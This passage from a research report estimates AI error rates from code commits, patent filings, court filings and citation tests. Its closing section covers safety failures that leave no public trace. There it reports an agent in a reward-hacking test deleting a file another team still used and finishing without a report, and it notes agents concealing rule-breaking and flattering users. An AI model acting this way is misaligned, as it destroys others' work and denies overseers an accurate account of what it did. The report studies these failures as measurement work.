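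Wang and colleagues mainly report something slightly different, which is how often their detector labels code with each type of flaw as AI-written. It labeled as AI-written 50.7% of the samples with one flaw in escaping output (marking special characters so that another program won't treat them as commands) and 43.1% of those with a type of weak cryptography, compared with less than 25% for vulnerabilities as a whole. They conclude that models reproduce bad coding practices from their training data.

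The detector is too inaccurate to establish this, though it may well be true. In testing, its false-positive rate was about 29%. At that rate, false positives alone could account for the overall share of vulnerabilities linked to AI, even if AI had caused none of them. The shares for particular flaws could be high because the code involved is short and repetitive, which leads the detector to classify it as machine-made.

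The paper is also inconsistent about repairs. In one part, AI accounts for a larger share of new vulnerabilities than of fixes in every programming language. In another, its share of fixes is higher than its share of new vulnerabilities throughout 2022 and for most of 2023.

Researchers could get better evidence by looking for the same flawed lines in projects with no programmers in common, then checking whether those lines existed before LLMs. Programmers have long copied code from websites and from one another, so recurrence alone doesn't point to AI. Researchers could also give common requests to several models and see which produce the flawed lines. If a model's typical output matched signed commits in unrelated projects, the match would be hard to explain without AI.

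### Why the results disagree

The studies examine different tasks. Liu and colleagues found that 1.7% of the AI commits in their data introduced a security issue. They also cite an experiment by Pearce and colleagues in which about 40% of the code that Copilot wrote contained a serious vulnerability. But Pearce and colleagues chose situations in which careless code would be insecure, and most commits in a real project don't involve such situations. A fairer comparison would include only commits that handle passwords, user input or other sensitive matters.

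Projects and languages also differ. In *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Schreiber and Tippe (2025) ran CodeQL on 7,703 files that credited an AI tool, collected in February 2024. CodeQL found no recognised weakness in 87.9% of them. Depending on the tool, 16% to 19% of the Python files had a weakness, compared with about 9% of the JavaScript files. The rate varied far more between languages than between tools within either language. If AI users write more Python than other programmers do, a comparison that doesn't match files by language will make AI look worse.

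OpenHands's higher revert rate may have a similar explanation. Of 28 projects that Khosravani and Mockus checked, 19 had adopted OpenHands within 30 days of starting. New projects contain more experiments, which programmers often discard.

Comparing only accepted pull requests favours the agents, because it leaves out whatever reviewers caught. If reviewers caught every bug, even a terrible agent would have a perfect record. In the Python projects that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues studied, people accepted about 85% of human pull requests but 77% of the agents', and only 38% of Devin's. Not every rejection means the agent failed, though. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues cite a manual check by Peralta and colleagues, in which the agent had failed at its task in only 35.7% of the rejected cases.

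These studies also can't show how code from the models of late 2026 compares with human code. None of them covers code from after April 2026, and Schreiber and Tippe's files are from early 2024 or before.

Finally, accounting for the size of changes can reverse which code appears to fail more often, AI or human. In a small sample, Khosravani and Mockus found that the median OpenHands commit added 52 lines and the median human commit added 28. The table applies those sizes and the two revert rates to 10,000 commits of each kind.

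| | OpenHands | People |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Later reverted | 138 | 103 |
| Lines added, if every commit has the median size | 520,000 | 280,000 |
| **Reverts per 1,000 commits** | **13.8** | **10.3** |
| **Reverts per 10,000 lines** | **2.7** | **3.7** |

People revert OpenHands' commits 34% more often than human commits, but 28% less often when counted per line. The per-line comparison is only an illustration, because it relies on the sizes of just 41 OpenHands commits and 58 human ones, and commit sizes vary enormously (one of the 41 added 143,802 lines).

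Neither the rate per commit nor the rate per line is right for every purpose. A reviewer who has to accept or reject a whole commit needs the rate per commit, but a programmer can lower that rate by splitting one change into several small commits. The rate per line accounts for longer changes having more places to go wrong, but padding can lower it. If OpenHands needs 52 lines for a job that a person does in 28, the extra lines lower its error rate per line without making the result more reliable.

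The fairest unit of comparison would be the completed task, such as one reported bug or one requested feature. Many projects list these tasks in a public issue tracker, and programmers often link their code changes to the relevant entry. Researchers could therefore compare how often tasks completed by agents and tasks completed by people need further repair.

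## What can patent records show?

Patent offices keep a detailed file on every application, but nobody has yet used these files to make a good estimate of how often AI fails in patents. Researchers have counted filings that people probably drafted with AI and tested AI drafts outside the patent system. No published study estimates how much patent application text AI wrote, or how many errors that text contains.

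### What a patent file contains

A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights for a limited time in exchange for explaining the invention to the public. In an application, the *specification* describes the invention, usually with drawings, and the *claims* define what the applicant wants to own. The disclosure requirement in US law calls for a description in "full, clear, concise, and exact terms" that would enable a skilled person to make and use the invention, according to *Measuring the drafting alignment of patent documents using text mining*.

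An examiner compares the claims with earlier publications, known as *prior art*, and sends the applicant written objections. The applicant replies with arguments or narrower claims, sometimes over several rounds. The file contains all of these documents.

Patent offices generally publish an application 18 months after its earliest filing date, and the public can then also read the examiner's objections and the applicant's replies. Many inventors begin with a *provisional application*, which secures a filing date cheaply. IP Australia's *Provisional patents and early-stage innovation* (2026) explains that the applicant then has 12 months to file a complete application, and that examiners do not assess the substance of the provisional one. If the applicant lets the provisional application lapse, its text normally stays secret.

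### What an AI error would look like

The most serious error in an AI-drafted patent would be a description that sounds right but doesn't teach a reader how to make the invention. The AI might also call part 14 a valve when the drawing shows a pump, cite prior art that doesn't exist, or rely on a made-up court decision in a reply to an examiner. Patents may include "prophetic" examples, which describe experiments the inventor has not carried out. If an AI describes one in the past tense, readers will mistake an imagined result for a real one.

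The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) allows AI drafting and imposes no general duty to disclose it, so researchers have to infer which applications involved AI. USPTO's *Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Tools in Practice* (2024) tells applicants to verify technical accuracy before filing, because a later correction may count as "new matter", which the rules forbid. Errors in the original description therefore tend to stay in the record, where researchers can look for them.

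People make these errors too, sometimes on purpose. *Patent Obfuscation* (2026) examines how firms make their patents hard to understand. Judging a description is also much harder than looking up a citation. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan, 2024) points out that a legal filing has no single correct wording to score an AI's draft against.

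### Australia's surge in self-filed applications

The best evidence that AI has changed patent filing comes from Australia, where the public can see a provisional application's title and who filed it, but not its text. In Patentology's *Are Patent Offices Being Inundated with Low-Quality AI-Generated ‘Slopplications’?* (2025), Mark Summerfield counted the provisional applications filed from January to October of each year.

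| Provisional applications, January–October | Average, 2020–2024 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed by the applicant | 934 | 993 | 2,563 |
| Filed by a patent attorney | 2,496 | 2,456 | 2,416 |

The only plausible explanation Summerfield can think of is that generative AI became cheap and widespread. Consistent with this, roughly four-fifths of the self-filed applications came from applicants with no earlier filing since 2010, and attorneys lost little work. The number of people suing without a lawyer in US federal courts rose similarly.

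Official figures for the whole year confirm the surge. IP Australia counted 6,867 provisional applications in 2025, up from 4,343, and the share of applicants without an attorney rose from 27% to 52%. One company registered on December 12 and filed 158 applications by the end of the month, according to Patentology's *Patent Filing Trends in 2025 Show Impact of AI* (2026). That is about eight a day, all naming the same inventor, which is hard to imagine without AI. Those applications also account for 6% of the national increase, so a few prolific users can distort a count of filings.

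These patent records don't measure how often AI makes mistakes. Summerfield could not read the applications, and he doesn't know whether people used AI to describe their own inventions or to come up with them. He expects most of the filings to fail, but that would not show that AI was at fault. He found that more than 90% of self-filed provisional applications from 2017, before LLMs, also led to no further action.

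If nine in ten applications lapse again, the public will see only the remaining tenth. These will come from the most committed applicants, some of whom will have hired an attorney to rewrite the text. An audit of published applications would therefore miss most of the surge, probably including the worst applications.

Summerfield looked for complete applications from the previous year that seemed to be AI-drafted and found none. Most of the self-filed applications had not yet reached their publication dates. Those filed in the first five months of 2025 should be public by December 2026, so someone could now repeat the search.

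Provisional applications in New Zealand rose from 416 to 745 in 2025, but Summerfield notes that other countries release too little information about unpublished filings for a similar analysis. Full applications have not surged in Europe or the US. Managing IP's *Is AI creating a bottleneck in the biotechnological and pharma fields?* finds no significant overall increase in European applications between 2020 and 2025. USPTO director Squires (2026) told Congress that new US filings rose 2% in fiscal 2025, to about 475,000.

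Digital Science's *U.S. Patent Applications Decrease Dramatically One Year After Reaching Record High* (2026) instead reports a 9% fall in US applications for 2025. This is probably because it counts applications when the patent office publishes them, so its 2025 figure mostly reflects filings from 2023 and 2024. A researcher who used published applications to date the arrival of AI could also mistake the year of publication for the year of filing.

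### Tests of AI-drafted patents

Two studies had AI tools write patent texts for a test. *Towards Automated Quality Assurance of Patent Specifications* (Chai, Wang and Wang, 2025) compared 80 human-written patents, published between 2015 and October 2022, with 80 AI drafts for the same inventions. All three researchers work for Patsnap, which sells patent software. Its tool, Eureka, wrote half of the drafts, and another company's tool, MindFlowing, wrote the rest. Experts marked the defects in anonymised texts.

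| Average per document | Human | Eureka | MindFlowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches of drafting rules | 2.70 | 4.40 | 3.78 |
| High-risk technical defects | 0.33 | 1.90 | 1.83 |
| Medium-risk technical defects | 2.05 | 1.05 | 2.28 |
| Low-risk technical defects | 1.91 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Drawings that disagree with the text | 0.14 | 1.21 | 3.41 |
| **All defects** | **7.13** | **9.04** | **12.14** |
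| Length in words | 5,330 | 4,577 | 2,756 |
| **Defects per 1,000 words** | **1.3** | **2.0** | **4.4** |

The human patents had more small slips, such as typing errors, but the AI drafts had between five and six times as many high-risk defects. These were mainly contradictions between sections or between the description and the claims. Some had nothing to do with the technology. In the section that states the technical field, the serious errors came from confusing an "invention" with a "utility model", a lesser type of patent right.

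The test itself partly explains MindFlowing's result for drawings, because the tool writes its main text without using them. MindFlowing accounts for roughly 130 of the 183 mismatches. Excluding all mismatches makes the gap between the three groups much smaller, with averages of 7.0 defects for the human patents, 7.8 for Eureka and 8.7 for MindFlowing.

Chai and colleagues made the task easier than real drafting by giving the tools the human patent's abstract, claims, technical description and drawings, whereas an inventor at home might start with a page of notes. But they compared unedited AI drafts with finished human documents, and a careful attorney would correct some of the defects before filing. The figures are therefore closer to a model error rate than to the rate of defects in patent records. Patsnap also has an interest in the results, which favour its tool over a competitor's and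 support the case for software that checks patents.

The other test, reported in *How Will AI Affect Patent Disclosures?* (2025), was whether AI can write a description that satisfies the disclosure requirement. Ouellette, Fang and Ouellette (a law professor, a former patent examiner and an engineering professor) gave ChatGPT-4o and two specialised patent tools, Edge and Vaero, four technologies in fluid dynamics. Two already existed, and two were hypothetical ideas that nobody knew how to build.

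The descriptions of existing technologies generally contained enough detail for a skilled researcher to reproduce the invention, but they also included some false or misleading statements. None of the tools found a workable solution for the hypothetical technologies, yet they still produced specifications that looked credible. Fang told Stanford University that the texts for both kinds were often good enough for the scrutiny examiners now apply.

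The result is an informed judgement, not a measured pass rate, because no patent office examined the texts, and four technologies from one field are too few to estimate a rate. But the test identifies a failure that would be hard to find in the record. If an office grants a patent on a device its owner can't build, the patent may block whoever later makes the device work. An examiner might also reject a genuine invention because an earlier AI-written document appears to describe it.

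Both studies used tools from 2025 or earlier. Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents* reports more recent conference remarks by current and former lawyers for Google and Meta, who said that experienced attorneys in blind tests often prefer AI-drafted patents to human ones. Conference remarks are weak evidence of how good the drafts are, and attorneys may prefer a well-written draft without testing whether its instructions work.

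### Invented authorities in trade mark disputes

Intellectual property offices have found hallucinated citations, but the clearest cases concern trade marks (protected names and logos) rather than patents. In *Hamlett v. Bronx Native* (2024), a lawyer's brief to the USPTO's trade mark board cited decisions that did not exist. He admitted he had not read the cases or tried to look them up, according to TTABlog (2024). The board struck the brief from the record.

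*Likely to confuse* (Hood, 2026) describes four British trade mark cases from 2025 with false or inaccurate authorities, mostly from people without lawyers. One man told the hearing that he had not used AI, then admitted afterwards that he had relied on AI summaries.

The US board's final decisions could provide little evidence of how common fake citations are, because few disputes reach one. According to the board's own figures in Hieber, Johnson and McCormack (2026), *Introduction to the Trademark Trial and Appeal Board (TTAB)*, 9,642 disputes over trade mark registrations ended without a decision in fiscal 2025 and only 190 ended with one. A search of final decisions would therefore cover less than 2% of the disputes that ended that year.

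It can also be uncertain whether AI caused an error. IP Ethics Law's *The Citation Snafu* discusses a practitioner whom the USPTO disciplined because his brief to the same board cited sources he had not read. He had found them through internet searches, and it's not clear that he used AI.

### Why examiners' objections are a poor measure

Examiners' objections are an imperfect measure of error, even though an independent expert reads every examined application and records what is wrong with it. Most applications draw at least one objection, whoever wrote them. Applicants often claim more than they expect to get and narrow their claims later, so an objection may reflect bargaining rather than a mistake.

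Examiners also differ greatly in how often they grant patents. IP Author's *User Interface Framework for Enhancing Content with Language Model Interactions*, a vendor's analysis of one public file, reports that the file's examiner had granted 83% of 617 completed applications, 28 percentage points above the average for that part of the USPTO. IP Author's *Intelligent Legal Document Generation* gives a grant rate of 52% for an examiner in another field. If AI users filed more in the second field, AI would appear to cause rejections.

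Researchers could compare applications before the same examiner and count only objections about disclosure. But examiners work under tight time limits and, as Ouellette and colleagues point out, often give disclosure less attention than novelty and obviousness. Suppose that 20% of AI-drafted applications and 10% of human ones have an inadequate description. If examiners object to 30% of the inadequate descriptions and 10% of the adequate ones, they will object to 14% of the AI-drafted applications and 12% of the human ones. The AI drafts would fail twice as often, but examiners would object to them only about one-sixth more often.

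The two examiners' cases took an average of three and four years to reach a final outcome, so many applications from 2025 won't have one until 2028 or 2029. Scrutiny may also change in the meantime. At the end of fiscal 2025 the USPTO had 788,229 unexamined applications, about 20 months' worth of new filings. *USPTO's Backlog Reduction Goals Unsustainable if Workforce Strain, Examiner Attrition Continue* (Brachmann, 2026) covers government auditors' concerns about the strain on examiners. If examiners have less time for each application, they could object less often even as the applications get worse.

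### A study that could give a rate

It is still an open question whether AI-assisted patents meet established quality standards, according to Berkeley Policy Institute's *Project on Quality Assessment for AI-based Patent Drafting*. Its researchers are developing a measure of patent quality and designing a blind comparison of AI and human drafts, but the current project does not include running the comparison.

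To estimate errors in real filings, researchers could draw random samples of applications from before ChatGPT and from 2025 onwards, matched by technology and by whether an attorney filed them. Experts who don't know the dates would judge whether each description explains how to make and use the invention. If 10% of the old applications and 15% of the new ones failed, the experts would have to read about 350 from each period for the difference to be twice its standard error.

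The researchers would also need to know the share of new applications that AI helped to write. They could estimate it from changes in word frequencies, as Holzwarth and colleagues did for biomedical papers, or by surveying applicants confidentially. If AI had helped to write half of them, the five-point rise would mean about ten additional failures for every 100 AI-assisted applications, assuming the failure rate without AI had stayed the same.

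Software could check larger samples for simpler errors, such as prior art that doesn't exist or drawings that contradict the text, but people would have to confirm the results. Chai and colleagues' program caught 96% of the mismatched drawings in their test and wrongly flagged 13% of the correct ones. Only about 4% of the drawings in the human patents had a real mismatch, so at those error rates nearly four in five of the program's flags on such patents would be wrong.

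Outsiders could run this study only on published applications, which leaves out most self-filed provisional ones. Patent offices hold the unpublished applications, so IP Australia, for example, could sample its 2025 provisional applications, including lapsed ones, and release only the totals.

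## Do failure rates in the records show how often the models fail?

Failure rates in the records don't by themselves show how often the models fail. They also depend on how people use the models and check their output, so a good model and a bad one can have the same rate. Researchers can measure the models' mistakes separately by giving the models prompts and checking every answer, but the results depend heavily on the task, on whether the models can search the web and on what counts as an error.

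### Three factors in one number

An invented reference ends up in an archive only if an author takes a reference from AI, the AI has invented it, and nobody removes it. The rate is therefore a product:

record rate = share of items supplied by AI × model error rate × share of errors that pass every human check

For arXiv in August 2025, Zhao and colleagues put the failure rate in the record at 0.39%. If the models invented 5% of the references they supplied and half of those went uncaught, AI must have supplied 15.6% of all references, because 0.156 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0039. If the models invented 20% and only a tenth of those went uncaught, AI must have supplied 19.5%. Both scenarios are plausible and give the same rate in the record, so that rate alone can't show which is right, even though the models' error rate is four times as high in the second.

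The failure rate in the records does set a minimum, because neither of the other two factors can exceed 100%. The models must have invented at least 0.39% of the references they supplied. If AI supplied no more than a fifth of all references, the minimum rises to 1.95%.

The share of invented references that passes every check depends mostly on authors, because institutions stop so few. At arXiv, 78.8% get past the moderators. If a tenth of invented references passed every check, authors must have let through about 13%. Evidence on how authors check references is thin. Xu and colleagues surveyed researchers and got 94 usable responses. Among authors, 41.5% admitted pasting ready-made reference entries without checking them, and 76.7% of reviewers did not check references thoroughly.

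Such answers can't simply go into the formula, which requires a share of errors rather than a share of people. Suppose half of the AI-supplied references come from a model that invents 5% of its references, and its careful users miss 10% of the invented ones. The other half come from a model that invents 30%, and its careless users miss 50%. The average user misses 30% of invented references, but users together miss 44% of them, because most go to the careless group.

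### What tests of the models find

Liu and colleagues ran the most useful test for court filings. They gave eight generations of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, the same 92 requests for legal documents. Each model had once been the default for free users, so people without lawyers probably used them. The researchers looked up more than 8,000 case citations, about 11 per document, in CourtListener and the commercial service Westlaw. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or the volume and page belonged to a case with a different name.

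The early GPT-3.5 models failed on about 25% of citations, the best version of GPT-4o (mid-2024) on 1.23%, and GPT-5.1 (late 2025) on 6.57%. Liu and colleagues rightly conclude that the rate is no longer falling consistently, but comparing GPT-5.1 with the best earlier model makes the increase look as large as possible. GPT-5.1 still failed only about a quarter as often as the early GPT-3.5 models.

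The prompts may also make the models look worse than they are in ordinary legal work. Liu and colleagues took real filings that contained material invented by AI and worked backwards to requests that could have produced them. One request was to write an objection to a recommendation that a plaintiff pay court fees, citing relevant cases. This method excluded requests that led to filings without invented material.

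*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) tested how often ten small and mid-sized models invented academic references on about 100 topics without web search. The rates ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but they depend on a strict matching rule. A program scored each reference from 0 to 100 for its similarity to a real paper, and Naser counted anything below 80 as invented. When another LLM searched the web for 75 references that had scored from 65 to 79, it found 71 of them. Counting all references with those scores as real cuts the overall rate from 41.7% to 17.4%, and the models' rates then range from 9.3% to 23.8%.

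Naser reports that the models invented 55.0% of references when asked for foundational papers and 74.1% when asked for recent ones. The overall rate of 41.7% is lower than both, so it must include other prompts, presumably those that gave the models a list of papers to choose from. Including these prompts lowers the headline rates, so they don't show how often the models invent references when working from memory.

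In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the *Lancet* audit, tested newer models, again without web search. They removed one reference from each of 69 published passages and asked the models to supply it. Of the 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that the researchers could not find in any of four databases. For the five models released in 2026, the share was 35.3%. Fifty of the passages had originally carried an invented reference, so real sources for them may be unusually hard to find.

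| Test | Models | Task | References invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Eight generations of ChatGPT, 2023–2025 | Draft a legal document | About 25% (early), 1.23% (best), 6.57% (GPT-5.1) |
| Xu and colleagues | 13 models, December 2024 to September 2025 | List 10 to 30 computer science papers | 14.2–94.9% |
| Naser | Ten small and mid-sized models | List papers or choose from a list | 11.4–56.8% (strict matching), 9.3–23.8% (looser) |
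| Topaz and colleagues | 26 models, March 2023 to May 2026 | Supply one missing biomedical reference | 10.2–98.4% |

None of these tests includes the leading models of late 2026. Demir tested some of that year's smaller models on a related failure. Each question quoted a court opinion that cited an earlier case, and the model had to choose what the earlier case had decided. In 1,670 of the questions, the correct answer was "none". Gemini 3.8 Flash, running on a low reasoning setting, chose a wrong option in 38% of these, and GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, did so in 86%. The newer model was much better at recognising that an answer was missing, but the test doesn't measure how often it would invent a case.

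Older tests are useful mainly for interpreting older records. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) reports hallucination rates from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2 on direct questions about randomly chosen federal cases. Those rates may help explain a filing from 2023, but they are of little use for interpreting one from 2026.

### How search and wording change the result

A model that can search the web may copy a reference from a real page instead of writing one from memory. *HalluHard* (2026), a test of difficult questions, compared the same models with and without search.

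| Hallucination rate | Research questions | Legal cases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 44.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 29.6% | 33.0% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 75.3% | 33.5% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 52.6% | 35.6% |

Search helped a great deal with research questions and much less with law, where it made no difference for GPT-5.2-thinking. This may be because much case law is in commercial databases. Xu and colleagues found no consistent benefit from search for computer science references, but they added search and an instruction to reason step by step at the same time, so they could not separate the two effects.

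Models with search also invent web addresses. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the links in answers from ten systems. They counted a link as invented if it failed and the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine had no copy of the page. By that rule, 3% to 13% of the links were invented, though some of these may have led to real pages that the archive never saved.

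Rao and colleagues then gave three models a small program for testing links. The share of broken links fell from between 4.9% and 16.0% to under 1%. A developer could therefore remove most broken links before anyone reads the answer, although a working link may still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim.

Failure rates also depend on what the user requests. Every model in Naser's test invented more references when asked for recent papers than for foundational ones. Naser also cites an experiment in which GPT-4o invented 6% of its references about major depression but 28% to 29% of those about less familiar disorders. A specialist who asks for recent papers on an obscure subject will therefore get far more invented references than a student who asks for foundational ones.

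Encouraging a model to cite sources can change how subjects rank by fabrication rate. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), legal questions had the lowest rate under every kind of prompt except the one that encouraged citation. Under that prompt, their rate rose above that of academic questions and nearly matched that of medical ones. Part of the increase came from legal answers containing more citations, with an average of 1.94 compared with 1.23 for academic answers. The legal rates were also low partly because the researchers counted a citation as fabricated only if they could check it, and they were unable to check legal citations far more often than others.

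In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) told models to admit uncertainty, and the models gave fewer confident wrong answers but no more correct ones. That would still lower the model error rate in the chain, because a missing citation can't mislead a court.

No model offered a citation in 3,030 answers to prompts that told it not to cite papers. Naser argues from this that invented citations are entirely a product of the request for them. But the result shows that the models followed the instruction, not what they do when a user doesn't mention references.

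### Putting a tested rate into the chain

A failure rate measured in tests narrows the possibilities only a little. The table shows what share of inventions must have passed every check to produce a record rate of 0.39%, given each of three test results for models from 2025, the year of the arXiv estimate.

| Model error rate | If AI supplied 10% of references | If AI supplied 40% |
|---|---|---|
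| 9.3% (GPT-5-mini, Naser, looser matching) | 42% passed | 10% passed |
| 14.2% (DeepSeek-V3.1, Xu and colleagues) | 27% passed | 7% passed |
| 50.9% (GPT-5, Xu and colleagues) | 8% passed | 2% passed |

The estimates range from 2% to 42%, which covers both careful and careless authors. The true range could be wider, since many authors in 2025 had tools with web search and their prompts differed from those in the tests.

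The share of references that came from AI is just as uncertain. Detectors and marker words measure only how much of the prose involved AI, not where the references came from. A survey could ask authors of recent papers where they found each of ten randomly chosen references. If it also asked which suggestions they had rejected as false, it would give rough values for two of the three factors, though authors may not remember or admit what they did.

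### How recorded errors can rise while models improve

Zhao and colleagues note that invented references kept increasing despite better reasoning models and tools that look up sources. The chain shows why invented references can increase even as models improve. In a hypothetical example, an archive receives 100,000 papers with 40 references each in each of two years.

| | Earlier year | Later year |
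|---|---|---|
| Papers whose authors took references from AI | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| References from AI in each of those papers | 10 | 20 |
| References supplied by AI | 100,000 | 600,000 |
| Model error rate | 10% | 4% |
| Share of errors that pass every check | 20% | 40% |
| Invented references in the archive | 2,000 | 9,600 |
| Record rate | 0.05% | 0.24% |

The share of the models' references that are invented falls by 60%, yet the archive receives almost five times as many invented references as before. If checking had stayed as good, the archive would still receive 4,800 invented references, 2.4 times as many as before, because AI supplies six times as many references.

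(The table ignores the references that authors delete, which would change the totals only slightly.)

Liu and colleagues found that later versions of ChatGPT put more citations in each document and cited less famous cases. Courts had cited the typical case in GPT-3.5's documents more than 500 times, compared with as few as 105 times for one version of GPT-4o. Lawyers are less likely to know obscure cases, and so less likely to notice a false one. Free databases are also less likely to contain obscure cases.

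*ResearchMath-14K* (2026) reports a similar change in answers to research-level mathematics questions. In all four pairs of older and newer models it compared, the newer model invented more references per answer, and in three pairs it invented several times as many. The number rose even where the invented share of the model's references had not. The paper suggests that developers now train models to use search tools and reward them for citing what they find. When the tools are missing, as they were in this test, the models may keep citing. If this conjecture is right, training meant to make answers better supported can lead to more invented references when search is off.

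The number of invented links in an answer depends on how many links the model gives, as well as how often it invents them. Rao and colleagues found that Google's deep research agent, which searches repeatedly and then writes a long report, gave 113 links per question and invented 13.3% of them, or about 15 per report. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with ordinary search gave about 16 links per question and invented 4.8% of them, or fewer than one per answer. The agent's error rate was less than three times as high, but it gave almost 20 times as many invented links.

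Checking can also become less effective even when people check as carefully as before. For example, a lawyer might look up two of the ten citations in each brief, and check the other eight only if either of the two is false. If the model invents 25% of citations, and the inventions are spread at random, this spot check often finds one, and 45% of the inventions go undetected. If the model invents only 6.57%, the spot check usually finds nothing, and 70% of the inventions go undetected. The model's error rate has fallen by 74%, but the number of false citations the lawyer files has fallen by only 59%.

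Asking a chatbot to do the checking may not help much either. Xu and colleagues gave 13 models with search switched on 50 genuine and 50 invalid references, and asked which were valid. On average, the models recognised only 23 of the invalid references and rejected most of the genuine ones. The models were from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### Can records rank models or vendors?

Records rarely show which model made the mistake. Four in five of the court entries for US lawyers name no tool, and reference lists never name one. Even when a court names a product, its users may have used any of several models, with or without search.

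Repeating the request is unlikely to reveal where an invented reference came from. Topaz and colleagues gave their 26 models the 50 passages that had carried an invented reference in print. The models seldom produced the same reference and usually made up a different one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between the new title and the published one was 0.34.

Coding tools are easier to identify, but those that sign more of their commits have more flaws attributed to them. Suppose two tools each write a million commits, and 100 of each tool's commits introduce a security flaw. One tool signs 90% of its commits and the other signs 10%. A search for signatures would attribute 90 flaws to the first and 10 to the second. Dividing each tool's count by its number of signed commits would remove the difference, if the signed commits are typical of that tool's work. A plain list of vulnerabilities,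 such as the one in which Claude Code dominates the recent entries, lacks this correction.

Different products also attract different users. If experienced lawyers pay for one product while people without lawyers rely on a free one, the free product will appear in more bad filings even if both run on the same model. A fair comparison would require similar users doing similar tasks, ideally assigned to a product at random.

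Prompted tests don't depend on users, but their rankings of the models differ. Three of them include both DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick. Xu and colleagues found that DeepSeek invented 14.2% of its references and Llama 45.8%. With Naser's strict matching, the rates were 28.9% for DeepSeek and 33.5% for Llama. With looser matching, Llama did slightly better, at 11.8% compared with 14.0%. Topaz and colleagues found that DeepSeek named a real paper with a working identifier in 45.4% of its responses, compared with 36.5% for Llama.

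How refusals are counted can also change which model ranks first. In the test by Topaz and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest invention rate per request, 10.2%, but it declined to give a reference in 52.1% of its responses. Of the references it gave, 21.3% were invented. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely declined and invented 13.0%. Someone who will use whatever reference the model gives is better off with a model that declines instead of inventing one, though someone who needs a reference for every request might prefer Sonnet 4.5.

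A ranking of vendors is even less meaningful, because each offers models of very different quality. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave a real paper with a working identifier in 75.8% of its responses, while two models that the company released for people to run themselves invented papers in 78.6% and 89.2% of theirs. Newer versions aren't always better, either. Naser found that OpenAI's small model improved greatly from one generation to the next, while Anthropic's got worse. Both changes appear under either matching rule, but they are smaller under the looser one.

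### What developers' logs would add

Companies that run AI services have logs with information that neither archives nor tests provide. For as long as the companies keep conversations, the logs contain the user's request, the model version, any web searches and the complete answer. A developer could take a random sample of answers that contain references and look up each reference. This would measure the model's error rate on the mix of subjects and wordings found in real use, and the developer could report the rate separately for answers with and without search.

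Logs would also help with the other factors, because they show how many references a service supplies each month. If the error rate in the logs fell while the rate in the public records rose, researchers would know that wider use or weaker checking was responsible for the rise. Developers benefit from a low figure, so an outside auditor should choose the sample and publish the rules for counting refusals and references that can't be checked.

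Logs alone don't show what happened after the user closed the chat. Many people ask for references out of curiosity and never put them in a document. Researchers could trace invented references from chats to published papers by sending developers a list of invented titles found in the papers and asking how many appear in their models' earlier answers. Models seldom invent the same title twice, so an exact match would be strong evidence of the source. The developer could return only the model version and the date, without revealing the conversation. It would have to exclude titles that the user had typed first, since people also paste in references for the model to format.

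The matches would give a minimum for the share of invented references that pass every check. If a service had supplied 200,000 invented references in a month and 3,000 of them later turned up in the archives, that share would be at least 1.5%. The true share would be higher, because some references would be in documents outside those archives or in papers whose authors had altered the references' titles. The method would not cover models that people run on their own computers, because their developers keep no logs of that use.

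## What can these studies say about AI safety?

Public records can show how often certain AI errors get past the people responsible for checking them. Most of the failures that worry safety researchers leave no trace in those records. Even if an archive contains few invented references, models could still flatter their users, give dangerous advice in private or hide that they have broken rules.

### Which failures leave a trace?

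An outsider can count a failure only if it ends up somewhere public and there is something to check it against.

| Failure | Where a trace may remain | Who could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | Published paper or court filing | Anyone with a database |
| Insecure code | Public project with its history | Anyone who can read or scan code |
| Flattery | Private chat | The user and the company that runs the service |
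| Harmful private advice | Private chat, perhaps a medical or police file that doesn't mention AI | The same, plus investigators who obtain the chat |
| Rule-breaking that an agent conceals | Log of the agent's actions, if someone kept it | Whoever runs the agent |
| Harm that nobody reports | Often nowhere | Often nobody |

A low rate of invented sources is weak evidence that the failures lower in the table are also rare, partly because a developer can reduce invented sources without reducing the other failures. The link-testing program that Rao and colleagues gave models removed most broken links, but it would not stop a model from praising a bad business plan.

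The causes may differ too. According to Kalai and colleagues, a model invents a citation because it lacks a fact and its training rewarded guessing. An agent that tampers with a test may have all the facts it needs and take a shortcut anyway. But both habits could come from training that rewards passing a check. If so, the two rates might rise and fall together across models, which researchers could test by measuring both rates in the same 20 models.

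### A staged test of cheating

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a test for *reward hacking*, in which an agent satisfies a task's checks while violating its intent. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

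In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. In a real company, the only trace of this failure might be a colleague puzzled by the missing file. Gray Swan could count the failure because its researchers had set up the store and knew what belonged there.

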